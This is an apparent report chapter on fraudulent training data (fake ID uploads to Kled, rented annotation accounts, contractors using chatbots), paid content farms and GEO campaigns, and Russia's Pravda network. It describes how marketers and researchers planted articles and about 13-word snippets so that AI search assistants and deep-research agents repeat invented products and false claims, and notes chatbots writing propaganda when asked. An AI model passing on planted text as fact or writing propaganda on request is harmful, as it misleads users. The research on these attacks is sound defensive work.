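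False identity papers finally led Kled to remove its app from Nigeria's app stores and block internet addresses from the country. Patel wrote that in one weekend, Kled's identity check received thousands of Japanese passports and identity cards with Nigerians' photographs edited in. (Sakwa quotes a smaller number from Patel, "over 500" in 48 hours.) Kled called the removal temporary and stayed open in the rest of Africa.

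Most of the fakes that Patel listed were crude. A black screen, for example, takes almost no effort to make, and software can spot it easily. Patel said that the fraud system caught such files quickly but that a startup couldn't afford to process them. This is plausible, because if 95% of uploads are worthless, Kled has to check twenty files to get one it can sell, compared with about 1.1 files when 10% are worthless. The checking cost per usable file is therefore about eighteen times as high.

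*Kled pulled its AI-training app from Nigeria* (2026), an article that the crypto exchange MEXC reposted, criticizes Patel for giving the 95% figure without a method, an audit or any outside check. Patel didn't explain what counted as fraud, so the figure may include accidental duplicates, such as a holiday photo uploaded twice. It is also unclear whether the rate counted files or accounts, or whether a few people with many accounts sent most of the files.

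Another objection in the article is that a company with working fraud detection shouldn't need to ban a whole country. The cost of checking at least partly explains the ban. The article's stronger argument seems to be that fraud depends on how a platform pays and screens people, so the platform partly explains a large gap in fraud between countries. Kled rewarded volume, so people sent large amounts of data.

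Kled's own site gives a very different figure. On *The Proof Behind the Data*, the company says it automatically rejects 7.21% of uploads as fraud on arrival, before any human review. This rate isn't limited to Nigeria. The site also lists 254,314 blocked uploads in 24 hours and 2,936,468 uploads in total. Dividing the first number by the second gives 8.7%, so the 7.21% probably covers a different period or set of files.

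The two figures can both be right. Patel's 95% is supposed to be the share of uploads from Nigeria that were fraudulent, by whatever method Kled used to determine that. The 7.21% is the share of uploads that software rejected, and it covers contributors in 41 countries. As a hypothetical example, if Nigerians sent one in eleven of all uploads, and 95% of theirs and 7% of everyone else's were fraudulent, the overall share of fraudulent uploads would be 15%. It would drop to 7% once Kled blocked Nigeria.

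A rejection rate also leaves out every fake that gets through, and includes genuine files that the software rejects by mistake. Let f be the share of fakes among uploads, with d (fakes caught) and r (genuine files wrongly rejected) as in the invented market for text. Then:

Share rejected = f × d + (1 − f) × r

Kled's site gives neither d nor r. Very different values fit a rejection rate of 7.21%, as these invented cases show.

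| Fakes caught (d) | Genuine files wrongly rejected (r) | Fakes among all uploads (f) | Fakes among accepted files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 1% | 7.0% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 1% | 12.7% | 6.8% |
| 20% | 1% | 32.7% | 28.2% |

The last column matters to buyers because they pay for the accepted files. Human review would lower the shares in that column, but Kled doesn't say how much such review catches. The company advertises outside audits against standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, but these cover how a company protects information, not whether a photograph is real.

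### Accounts for rent

In theory, annotation companies have more control over their workers than Kled has over people with phones. They check an identity document, address, phone number and tax details before giving anyone work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation from a 2024–2025 reporting fellowship, found people on Facebook and WhatsApp trading accounts that had passed those checks.

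Most of the accounts belonged to Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, one of the largest annotation companies. Outlier pays according to local wages, so the same task earns more on a German account than on a Kenyan one. A European with the right papers opens an account, lets somebody in a poorer country do the work, and splits the pay with them. The worker connects through a residential proxy, which makes the connection appear to come from a home in the account's country.

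The reporters advertised for workers under a Romanian alias, offering 40% of an account's earnings. Six people in Kenya replied, and one said a Canadian account owner already paid 50%. Another seller offered an Indian account for $25, which attracted little interest because wages there are low. A man calling himself Felix, who was looking for Spanish residents to open accounts, claimed to get ten false accounts a day. These claims come from the traders themselves, who had reason to exaggerate.

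Buyers in this market can't check quality either. The reporters tried to buy an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. They sent the agreed $70, then $30 more for a "fraud extension". The seller then demanded another $50 and never handed over the account.

If the offer had been real, the buyer would have earned the $70 back in two hours. The buyer loses the account if Outlier bans it, so the purchase price acts as a very small deposit. One trader told the reporters that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, and then asked for more work.

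Data from a rented account isn't necessarily bad. One of the Kenyan workers, who does maths and chemistry tasks, said that the way to avoid suspension was to submit good work, and a correct proof is equally useful whoever wrote it. But if a developer is paying to learn which of two sentences sounds more natural to an Italian, and the person using the Italian account has never lived in Italy, the answer may be worth little. A check on the quality of the work may miss this fraud, because the deception is about who did the work.

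Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates and deactivates suspicious accounts. It didn't directly answer whether it could be sure that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. Workers in Europe said the company had recently become stricter.

### When annotators ask a chatbot

Even a worker with a genuine account can hand the task to a chatbot. Cox (September 2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that multiple contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for doing this. Some of OpenAI's contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers, for example on whether the chatbot flattered the user.

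The report draws on internal documents and three anonymous contractors, two of whom said people had lost work for using AI. One said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". An internal document indicates that a single project can involve more than 10,000 contractors, so even hundreds of dismissals might be a small share. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), which summarizes the report, gives no rate.

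In 2025, Inc. magazine described a similar problem at Scale AI. It found from internal documents that contractors on a project for Google had submitted gibberish and chatbot text. Scale AI disputed the story and said it removed spam before anything reached its customers.

The best-known estimate of how many paid online workers use language models to do their tasks dates from 2023. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. They recorded keystrokes to see who had pasted text, and trained a classifier to tell human summaries from ChatGPT's. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

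That study was small and covered only summarising, which is about the easiest job to give to a chatbot. The researchers could also train their classifier on summaries of the same kind that they knew were human, because people wrote them before ChatGPT existed. Annotation companies usually lack that advantage. The OpenAI dismissals are much more recent and concern the kind of work that developers buy today, but they show only that the practice continues, not how many people do it.

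General-purpose detectors pass some machine-written text as human (false negatives) and flag some human text as machine-written (false positives). A single accuracy figure doesn't show what share of the people flagged did not use AI, which depends on how common AI use is. Suppose a project has 10,000 contractors, and its detector misses 20% of those who use AI and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. If 10% of the contractors use AI, the detector flags 980 people, 180 of whom did not use it. If only 1% use AI, it flags 278 people, of whom 198, or 71%, did not use it.

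About a year and a half after ChatGPT's launch, Gizmodo reported that writers were losing work after AI detectors flagged their writing. One writer couldn't believe it when a writing platform suspended their account for "excessive use of AI". At the time, some detector companies were advertising accuracy as high as 99.98%.

OpenAI's contractors apparently don't use AI detectors, because the internal guidelines tell those who review other contractors' work not to use GPTZero or any similar tool. The guidelines say "They are not reliable." Reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, too many dashes and unusually fast work, and are told to judge the overall pattern. That may be sensible, but it gives OpenAI no error rate. One contractor described Slack channels where people post examples, ask "Is this AI?" and are often told yes, but nobody in the channel can know how often that answer is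 right.

Much annotation also leaves no text for a detector to examine. If a contractor asks a chatbot which of two answers is better and clicks on its choice, the click looks the same as an honest one. Response times might reveal the cheating, but the contractor can wait a few minutes before clicking.

It is also not always clear what should count as fake or machine-written. A contractor might form an opinion in Swahili and have software translate it into English. OpenAI's guidelines forbid reviewers from doing this, and from using the writing tool Grammarly, although the judgement would still be the person's own. A detector could flag the translation but miss a chatbot's opinion that someone had reworded.

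Some buyers avoid having to detect machine-written text by choosing text that predates ChatGPT. *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026) describes how ISBNdb, a book-database company, pitches printed books from before 2022 to AI labs, and how firms buy between 1,000 and a million at a time. This works well for prose in general but not for annotation, since ratings of a 2026 model's answers can't date from before 2022.

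### Why nobody publishes a reliable rate

A seller who publishes a high rate of fakes scares off customers. One who publishes a low rate can't easily prove it, and any competitor can publish a lower one for free. Kled's 7.21% is useful advertising because it suggests that the company is catching something, and a rate near zero would make buyers wonder whether it was checking at all. (The 95% could also help with buyers, as a sign of strictness, whatever harm it does to honest users in Nigeria.)

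Buyers also have reasons to stay silent. Admitting that some training data was fake would make the finished model look worse, and listing their purchases would help competitors. Kled promises never to name a customer, and argues that a dataset's subjects and countries reveal a developer's plans. Even a careful buyer can audit only the datasets it has licensed.

Publishing how a check works would also help people beat it. In its guidelines, OpenAI tells reviewers not to explain why they suspect someone, because "It is easier for them to hide if they know what you look for." This is a good reason to keep the method private, but critics of Kled's 95% objected to being given a rate without a method.

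An outside auditor could avoid some of these problems. It could draw a random sample of accepted files, ask the contributors for originals or other evidence, and publish only the share that failed. For annotation, it could pay some workers to complete tasks under supervision and compare their answers with those of the other workers. Either method would cost much more per item than running a detector, and the seller, who would be paying for the audit, might not want to know the result.

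### Money or sabotage?

On this evidence, these cases are fraud or spam rather than poisoning, because none of them shows that anyone wanted to change a model. A person who uploads a black screen wants the payout, and the picture contains nothing a model could learn that would benefit them. The people renting accounts wanted higher wages, and the OpenAI contractors presumably wanted to finish sooner. Their work can still do damage. If contractors let ChatGPT grade its own answers, the developer pays for human judgement and gets the model's preferences instead.

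Someone who does have that purpose could exploit the same weaknesses. AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether the account trade could give malicious actors access to sensitive material, but got no direct answer. A saboteur or a marketer could also use a rented account to write or grade examples for post-training.

Someone who wanted to shift a model's answers on one subject would be less likely to appear in the evidence so far. Rejection systems and suspicious reviewers mostly catch people who are trying to save effort, and this person would have good reason to do careful, honest work on every other subject.

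## How do content farms and marketers profit from AI crawlers?

Unlike people who sell data, content farms and marketers get no payment when an ordinary crawler takes their pages, so they have to earn their money from people.

### What a content farm lives on

Advertisers pay a content farm for views and clicks. Online shops pay it a referral fee when a reader follows a link and buys something. Other sites may pay it to link to them, because search engines treat a link as a sign that a page is worth showing.

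As a made-up example, suppose an article costs one cent to generate and ads bring in $5 per thousand views. Two views then cover the cost. If one reader buys a $100 vacuum cleaner through a link that earns the farm a 4% commission, the $4 pays for 400 more articles. A farm can therefore profit even if only a few of its articles find readers.

Google describes some of the usual methods in its spam policies. A farm may buy the lapsed web address of an elementary school and fill the site with casino pages, or copy other people's articles and swap in synonyms. Google forbids selling links to improve a search ranking, but accepts paid links that are labeled as sponsored.

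In 2023, the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, found that sites built mainly to show ads took 15% of the spending in its sample of automated ad purchases. Its later reports showed a much smaller share, after advertisers began to block such sites.

A crawler that gathers training data only adds to a content farm's hosting bill, so farms are scraped mostly as a by-product of chasing search traffic. AI developers can also use the text in ways that reduce the farm's traffic. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain says that Google now sends as much as 70% less traffic to other sites for certain kinds of searches, because people stop at the AI summary. That figure covers websites in general, and content farms may have lost more or less.

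### How much new text is machine-written?

Two marketing companies have published widely quoted estimates of how much online content is machine-written. One of them, Graphite, ran 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl, published between January 2020 and May 2025, through a commercial AI detector. It counted an article as machine-written if the detector attributed more than half of the text to AI. By that rule, about half of new articles have been machine-written since late 2024.

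Ahrefs, which sells tools for improving search rankings, looked at 900,000 English pages that its crawler first found in April 2025, one from each site. It reported that 74% contained some machine-written text, but only 2.5% were wholly machine-written and nearly 72% were a mixture. The two companies' figures differ at least partly because Ahrefs counts pages with any machine-written text, while the other company counts articles that are mostly machine-written.

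In Graphite's tests, its detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-generated and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-4o. If those rates held everywhere, a measured share of 50% AI-generated articles would mean a true share of about 48%. But content farms can use other models or edit the output, and the detector may miss more of that text.

Neither company measured content farms. The Ahrefs figure includes a dentist's page about fillings that a chatbot tidied up, but misses farms that pay people to write low-quality articles. The estimates also stop in spring 2025. People see less of this text than the totals suggest, since Graphite found that about 86% of the articles in Google's search results were human-written. Sites with active editors may differ too. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff estimated in 2024 that roughly 5% of newly created English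 Wikipedia articles contained machine-written text.

### Charging the crawler

Crawling fees could change what a content farm gets from AI developers. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, began a closed test of "pay per crawl" in July 2025. A crawler's operator must agree to pay a fee for each request before getting the text. The site's owner sets one price for the whole site, so a page of filler earns as much per request as a careful investigation.

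Suppose a content farm generates 100,000 pages at one cent each, and crawlers pay a tenth of a cent per page. The pages cost $1,000 and each complete crawl brings in $100, so the farm breaks even after ten crawls. A cheaper model would lower that number, and the farm could keep adding pages for as long as crawlers kept paying. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth already leads crawlers that ignore a site's rules through a maze of machine-written pages to waste their time, and such a maze would make money if crawlers paid a fee for each page.

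There is no published evidence that anyone has built a site to collect crawler fees. The market may be too small so far, and a developer can refuse to pay an unknown site or cap what it spends there. But the developer still has to decide whether to pay for a page before seeing it, a problem known as Arrow's information paradox.

Other schemes base payment on use. Really Simple Licensing, a standard that Reddit, Yahoo and other publishers backed in 2025, lets publishers state their terms in a file that crawlers can read. They can ask for payment per crawl or each time an AI system uses the page in an answer, but the file can't force anyone to pay. Perplexity, an AI search company, shares subscription revenue with publishers according to visits, citations and the actions of AI agents. Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, launched in February 2026, also ties payment to use.

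Under such terms, a farm earns nothing from pages that no AI system needs. But a scheme that pays for citations rewards anyone who can get a page cited, even a bad one, and marketers have become fairly skilled at that.

### Twenty minutes of work

In February 2026, Germain wrote an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It ranked him first in a South Dakota contest that never took place. The Donut's *It’s surprisingly easy to ‘hack’ the leading AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the article took about 20 minutes to create. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews summaries at the top of Google's search results were repeating its claims as fact. Anthropic's Claude reportedly did not.

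Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Google's search-trend data for Germain's topic is a flat line, so there was little competition. A second invented article, about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping, also got into the AI Overviews.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article that named her as a later champion, but the AI answer still named Germain. By then his BBC story and a few blog posts had repeated his claim, which he thinks was probably the main reason. The BBC story had said the claim was false, so even a correction may have helped support it.

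Companies promote their products through web pages that chatbots cite. Germain told Scientific American about research on what ChatGPT cites when people ask for the best of something. In "something like 44 percent of cases", he said, it was a blog post in which a company ranked itself first, followed by ten competitors. He didn't name the research or make clear whether the 44% refers to answers or to cited pages. He also found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study a company had put online.

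### An invented concept, an opinion and a product

In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how often planting content works on ten AI search systems, including ChatGPT, Google AI, Perplexity and several Chinese assistants. They first asked each system 120 questions to find out which sites it cited most often. On Baidu's assistant Wenxin, 20 sites supplied 70.8% of the citations. The researchers then tried to post on 22 publishing platforms connected to frequently cited sites, and found that 15 had low or medium barriers for new accounts.

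For the main experiment, the researchers wrote articles about an invented concept, an opinion on a widely discussed subject, and an invented product. Each article contained distinctive names, phrases or figures that no AI system or web search had returned beforehand. They posted one article per topic on each of nine platforms, 27 in all, and questioned the ten systems every day for a week.

| Topic | Systems that cited the articles | Answers citing them, from the first citation on | Answers repeating planted details, from the first citation on |
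|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

These percentages overstate how well the method works, because they leave out every system that never cited the articles and every day before the first citation. Across all 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. If each topic accounted for about a third of the answers, articles about the concept were cited in roughly 39% of answers on that topic, compared with 9% for the product and 5% for the opinion. Planted details about the product appeared in at most six of about 335 answers.

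The opinion probably failed largely because it had to compete with what people had already written. The product result is harder to interpret because nobody else had written about the product itself, but the questions were requests for recommendations and comparisons, where real products were available. Liu and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, because the topics differed in several ways.

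Planting articles worked better in a follow-up with ten more invented topics, including products, places and food. Three articles per topic were enough to affect at least one system for nine of the ten topics, and 29% of all 2,100 answers repeated planted details. However, all ten topics were new to the web, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a marketer could displace well-known running shoe brands.

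In all five matched comparisons, AI systems picked up an article on a frequently cited platform before one on a rarely cited platform. The best of the rarely cited platforms needed 20 articles before any system picked one up. The worst, a self-hosted WordPress site, had no citations a week after publishing 40 articles. Germain needed only one article on his own site, perhaps because search engines had already indexed it or because nobody else was writing about hot dogs and journalists.

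Posting more articles on a good platform brought diminishing returns. Six invented topics, with between one and 20 articles each on the Chinese portal Sohu, received between 24 and 128 citations. Twenty times as many articles brought about five times as many citations, but each article count was tested on a different topic, so other differences between the topics may have affected the result.

### Promotion by the hundred thousand

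Agencies sell this kind of work as generative engine optimization, or GEO. Liu and colleagues found entry prices from $29 to $2,500 a month among English-language providers. They then paid a Chinese vendor $14 to promote an invented medical imaging technique. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor delivered 13 posts on five platforms, using accounts that had previously posted about unrelated businesses. An hour later, ByteDance's assistant Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated details from it. One purchase isn't enough to estimate a success rate, but this attempt cost only about $1.08 per post.

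In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped a promotion network of this kind. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company, noted which accounts published them, and searched for the names of those accounts' other clients. This led to more accounts, which they included if the posting looked coordinated, for example if several accounts wrote about the same obscure brand within a day of each other. They analysed 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms, with an estimated 466,357 promotional articles.

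These accounts have very few followers. The median account in the network had nine on Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles. Many have names that sound like news outlets or experts. Their standard product is a ranked list with the client at the top. Such lists rose from 16% of promotional articles on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. Most clients sell ordinary things, but health products made up 17% of the promotion for lesser-known brands, and financial services made up 14%.

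To find out whether assistants use these articles, Tang's team asked nine of them buyers' questions and traced 1,580 cited pages. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages. Including apparent copies on other sites raises the share to 7.2%, and including every page that names the client, even in genuine news coverage, raises it to 20%. Wenxin cited the network most, with 18% of its cited pages written by the network's accounts. ChatGPT cited none of the network's articles or recognizable copies of them, though 16% of the pages it cited named a client.

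In a second set of questions about 14 heavily promoted clients, the assistants named the client in 52% of answers and the leading brand in its category in 68%. There is no measurement from before the campaigns, so some of these lesser-known brands might have been named anyway. Clients that published more were not named more often. Clients came up in nearly every answer in some categories, such as exam preparation, and hardly ever in others, such as cat food and air conditioners.

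The strongest sign of influence is that assistants sometimes repeat claims the network invented. One bicycle brand's campaign used 188 accounts and 1,185 articles, many of which claimed that road bikes have a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens", with the brand as king. Wenxin gave this ranking in two out of three runs. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the brand's title to commercial promotion.

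The agencies' profits are therefore easier to see than their clients'. In the $14 purchase, the vendor was paid before any assistant cited the articles. The client can't easily judge what it bought, because it can't see what the assistant would have said without them. Agencies also promote themselves this way. When Tang and colleagues asked assistants to recommend a GEO agency, 21 of 25 answers named at least one that advertised through the network.

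Promotion also doesn't always hide unfavourable facts that are on record. The network had published articles defending one client, a stock-advisory service that had received a regulatory penalty, but 19 of 25 answers about the service's reliability still mentioned the penalty.

### Comments on Reddit

Reddit is an obvious place to try the same thing in English. It has licensed its users' posts to Google and OpenAI since 2024, and AI assistants cite it heavily. The licence fees go to Reddit. Marketers plant comments there so that they will appear in the assistants' answers, where they look like advice from ordinary customers.

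404 Media has repeatedly reported on companies that fill Reddit and other often-cited sites with inauthentic posts about their products. In 2024, for example, a tool called ReplyGuy offered to find relevant Reddit discussions and post replies mentioning a customer's product.

Reddit's volunteer moderators provide more direct evidence. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that after an early draft of the paper drew publicity, moderators of forums about medical supplements acknowledged that people were already planting comments to influence AI answers, and changed how they moderate.

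Reddit is harder for marketers to use than many of the Chinese platforms. Liu's team rated its barriers as high because many forums require karma (points earned from other users' votes) and moderators often delete posts. Marketers can get around these barriers with accounts that already have a history. Moderators presumably catch the clumsier comments, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much covert promotion remains.

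### Why these results concern retrieval

None of these experiments shows that anyone changed a model. Doubao cited the $14 posts within an hour, and assistants picked up Germain's hot dog page in a day. That is too fast for training, so the assistants must have found the pages through retrieval. Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude training-data poisoning from their work.

They also deleted all 27 articles after 11 days. Citations fell, but Doubao was still citing the deleted text on the concept when the measurements ended four days later, probably from a stored copy. If the models had learned from the text during training, deleting the web pages would not have changed what they had learned.

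A more direct test is to ask the same question with web search switched off. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) uses this method to separate what AI search engines find online from what their models learned in training. If a model still named the invented product, the name was probably in its training data.

The same articles may later end up in training data. Many are on public sites that crawlers visit, and developers can also get Reddit comments through its licences. But a citation in an assistant's answer is no evidence that the assistant was trained on the cited article, and the same is true of state propaganda in chatbot answers.

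### Google's rule and the thirteen-word comment

In 2011, Google lowered the search rankings of content farms. On May 15, 2026, it clarified that its spam policies also cover generative AI responses in Search. According to PPC Land (2026), the clarification applied existing rules to AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, without adding new ones. The policies now define spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". A site that breaks them may rank lower or disappear from the results.

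Other companies' assistants could still cite a page that Google has demoted. *What Drives AI Citations?* found that AI search engines cite mostly from the top of their own rankings, which differ from those of Google and Bing.

Google began rolling out a spam update in June that enforces its policies, including this one. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* notes that Google hadn't said how it would detect manipulation of AI answers, or how it distinguishes manipulation from earning a mention. It's unclear, for example, whether asking happy customers to post reviews would count as manipulation.

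Research by Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech shows why detection is difficult. They studied deep-research agents, which are AI systems that run many searches and write a report from the results. Across 176 questions on 11 topics, three open-source agents got 17% to 23% of their pages from sites where users write the content. The same page often came up for many questions about a topic, so an advertiser can add a comment to that page without knowing exactly what anyone will ask.

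The researchers added about 13 words to the short description of one page in the search results before the results reached the agent. They didn't post anything on Reddit. In one case, they added a sentence recommending a fictitious restaurant called Sol Azteca to the description of a discussion about Mexican food in Austin, and the agent's report described the restaurant as "highly recommended". Reports named the planted product or place in 38% to 51% of runs in which the altered result reached the agent, and in 22% to 37% of all runs, including those in which the page never came up.

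The planted text was less effective on longer pages, but it still worked. When the researchers added about 130 words to the end of a complete Reddit discussion, agents that retrieved the discussion named the target in 30% to 53% of reports. In a test on 460 varied questions about supplements, 10% of reports overall mentioned a nonexistent compound. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT's or Gemini's research agents without putting false claims on the live web. They also didn't measure how long moderators would leave such comments up.

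The researchers then looked for a defence. Software can sometimes detect tampering because the text reads strangely, but here the planted text was more fluent than real comments. A filter for odd-sounding text would have removed genuine users' comments and kept the advertisers'. Comparing the finished reports with clean ones didn't help either, because a single added recommendation changes a report very little. Asking a language model to screen every retrieved page would increase the number of model calls by 33% to 61%, and the researchers give no figure for how much planted text it would catch.

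Blocking all user-written sites stops the attack, but Zhang's team objects that it also removes the experience of real customers, which is often why people search Reddit. The measured loss was small, with the average quality score of one agent's reports falling from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers argue, plausibly, that such scores barely reflect what first-hand accounts add, but this means their case against blocking rests more on argument than on data. Blocking also wouldn't have stopped Germain, who used his own website.

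Tang and colleagues suggest watching accounts instead of individual articles. Forty accounts that recommend the same bicycle in the same week look suspicious, even though each article may look normal. Assistants could also treat those forty articles as one source. Advertisers can respond by spacing out their posts or using more accounts, but that would at least raise their costs.

The network in China has already had to adapt. In March 2026, a national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product, and regulators began a campaign against the practice. The number of accounts publishing promotional articles each month didn't fall, but ranked lists dropped from 50% of promotional titles on the main Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026. The bicycle brand kept using ranked lists until early September, when its accounts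 switched within days to other formats, including articles that warned readers about misleading rankings and then explained where the brand really stood.

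## Have influence operations got propaganda into AI models?

Governments want chatbots to repeat their claims for much the same reason that companies want chatbots to recommend their products. Chatbots do sometimes cite and repeat state propaganda that they find through web search. Text from openly state-run media has also got into training data, and models have memorised some of it. The evidence is much weaker for the Pravda network, the operation that researchers most often accuse of targeting AI models. Its articles turn up in search-based answers, but nobody has shown that a model learned anything from them in training.

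### The Pravda network

VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign influence operations, exposed the Pravda ("truth" in Russian) network in February 2024. The network does no reporting. Its software copies articles from Russian media such as RT and TASS and posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels, translates them, and publishes them on dozens of nearly identical sites. Most sites target a country or a language, and a few cover an organisation such as NATO or a politician such as Emmanuel Macron. By early 2025 the network had 97 sites, according to the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025).

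The figure of 3.6 million articles in 2024, which news reports often give for the network, is a yearly rate estimated from a 48-hour sample in early 2025. The American Sunlight Project (ASP), a research group in Washington, counted the articles on ten randomly chosen sites and scaled up the average of about 213 per site. The Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the articles, so a different ten sites could have given a very different total. The true rate is probably higher, because the sample missed some of the busiest sites. The one aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites together.

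Many of these articles are copies of each other, so the network has far fewer distinct stories than pages. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, traced 207 false claims to the network.

Hardly anyone reads the sites. The American one had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. At the pace ASP measured a few weeks later, it would publish more than 50 articles for every visit. The median Telegram channel in the network had eight subscribers. Twelve of the network's X accounts still worked, with about 20 followers each, and they all followed one another.

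### Who is it for?

ASP concluded that the sites' most likely audience was machines, and called the technique LLM grooming. The sites look neglected. They have no search function, the scrolling often fails, pictures overlap, and automatic translation has turned BRICS into "BRIKS" on several of them. RT's website has a clear layout and a working search function, so Russian propagandists can build for human readers when they want to. The Pravda sites are easier for crawlers to use than for people. DFRLab found that the English-language site has a sitemap, a list of pages that lets a crawler find everything quickly.

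John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives, "we can actually change worldwide AI".

This evidence is suggestive, but most of it shows only that the operators don't care about human visitors. A sitemap helps Google's search crawler as much as it helps an AI developer's. Dougan's remark shows that someone was promoting the idea in Moscow, but not what this network is for. Sources disagree about when the network started. ASP dates it to February 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, and argues that the timing also fits. NewsGuard dates the launch to April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT.

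ASP gives two other explanations, which could both be true. The operators may want to saturate the web so that people come across their claims somewhere, or they may want people to see the same claim in several places, since repetition makes a claim easier to believe. Neither aim requires anyone to visit a Pravda site directly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles and X's Community Notes had cited the network, which puts its claims on more reputable sites than its own.

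The network may also be partly for show. *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?* mentions a theory that it exists to signal Russian influence to Western observers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) points out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their reach to justify their budgets. An operator who has to report impressive totals to a sponsor might well publish millions of pages in dozens of languages and make no effort to attract readers. This is a guess about how the operators get paid, but it fits the neglected sites about as well as LLM grooming does.

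### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). They debunked the claims in 48% of answers and were inconclusive in 18%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*. Seven chatbots cited Pravda articles directly.

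A month later, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

The two teams asked different kinds of questions. NewsGuard's audits use three kinds of prompt for each claim: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a "malign actor" request for help spreading it. Alyukov's team asked only neutral yes-or-no questions, such as whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social. A hypothetical chatbot that repeated false claims in response to 5% of neutral questions, 25% of leading ones and 70% of malign ones would average 33% in an audit like NewsGuard's but score 5% in one like Alyukov's.

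Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters and for not publishing them all. They also say NewsGuard counted some answers as repeating a claim even though the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* calls the company's leading and malign prompts "a feature, not a bug", because some people look for confirmation and some propagandists use chatbots to write. That is a fair reason to test such prompts. But when a chatbot complies with a request to write propaganda, its answer shows weak safeguards and is little evidence of whether planted articles influenced the model. The 33% figure therefore can't be used to measure how well LLM grooming works.

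The subject of a question, as well as its wording, affects whether the answer cites Pravda. Three of the 13 questions were about famous claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and none of the 96 answers to them cited Pravda. All 34 citations were in answers to five narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Hardly any reliable outlets had written about these claims. Researchers call this lack of coverage a data void, and Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the citations better than manipulation does.

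The paper argues that successful grooming would make chatbots cite Pravda in answers to many kinds of question. It accepts that a campaign could target data voids, which are subjects with few other sources, but argues that Pravda doesn't, because it copies popular and obscure stories alike. The network does seem to have little effect on well-covered subjects, but grooming and data voids aren't really competing explanations. A network that translates everything it can find will fill many data voids without targeting them, and a chatbot that cites it there is still passing on text the network planted.

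As with the marketers' articles, these citations are signs of retrieval and don't show what happened in training. Gemini supported false claims in 14 answers, two thirds of the total, and never cited Pravda. Those answers may have come from training data or other web pages, or Gemini may have made them up, and it's impossible to determine which from the audit.

The sample is also effectively smaller than 416, because it consists of 13 questions repeated many times. Copilot cited Pravda in all eight of its answers to each of three questions. The paper calls the study preliminary and says that it doesn't support confident generalisations.

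NewsGuard's later rounds each test false claims from that month's news, whoever spread them, so they differ from the earlier rounds in subject as well as date. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares 18% false answers in August 2024 with 35% in August 2025. But NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) found only 20%, so comparing August 2024 with July 2025 would have shown almost no increase. Chatbots also gave no answer 31% of the time in August 2024, but always answered a year later. Among only the questions they answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%. The share of all questions on which they debunked the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%.

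### Audits from 2026

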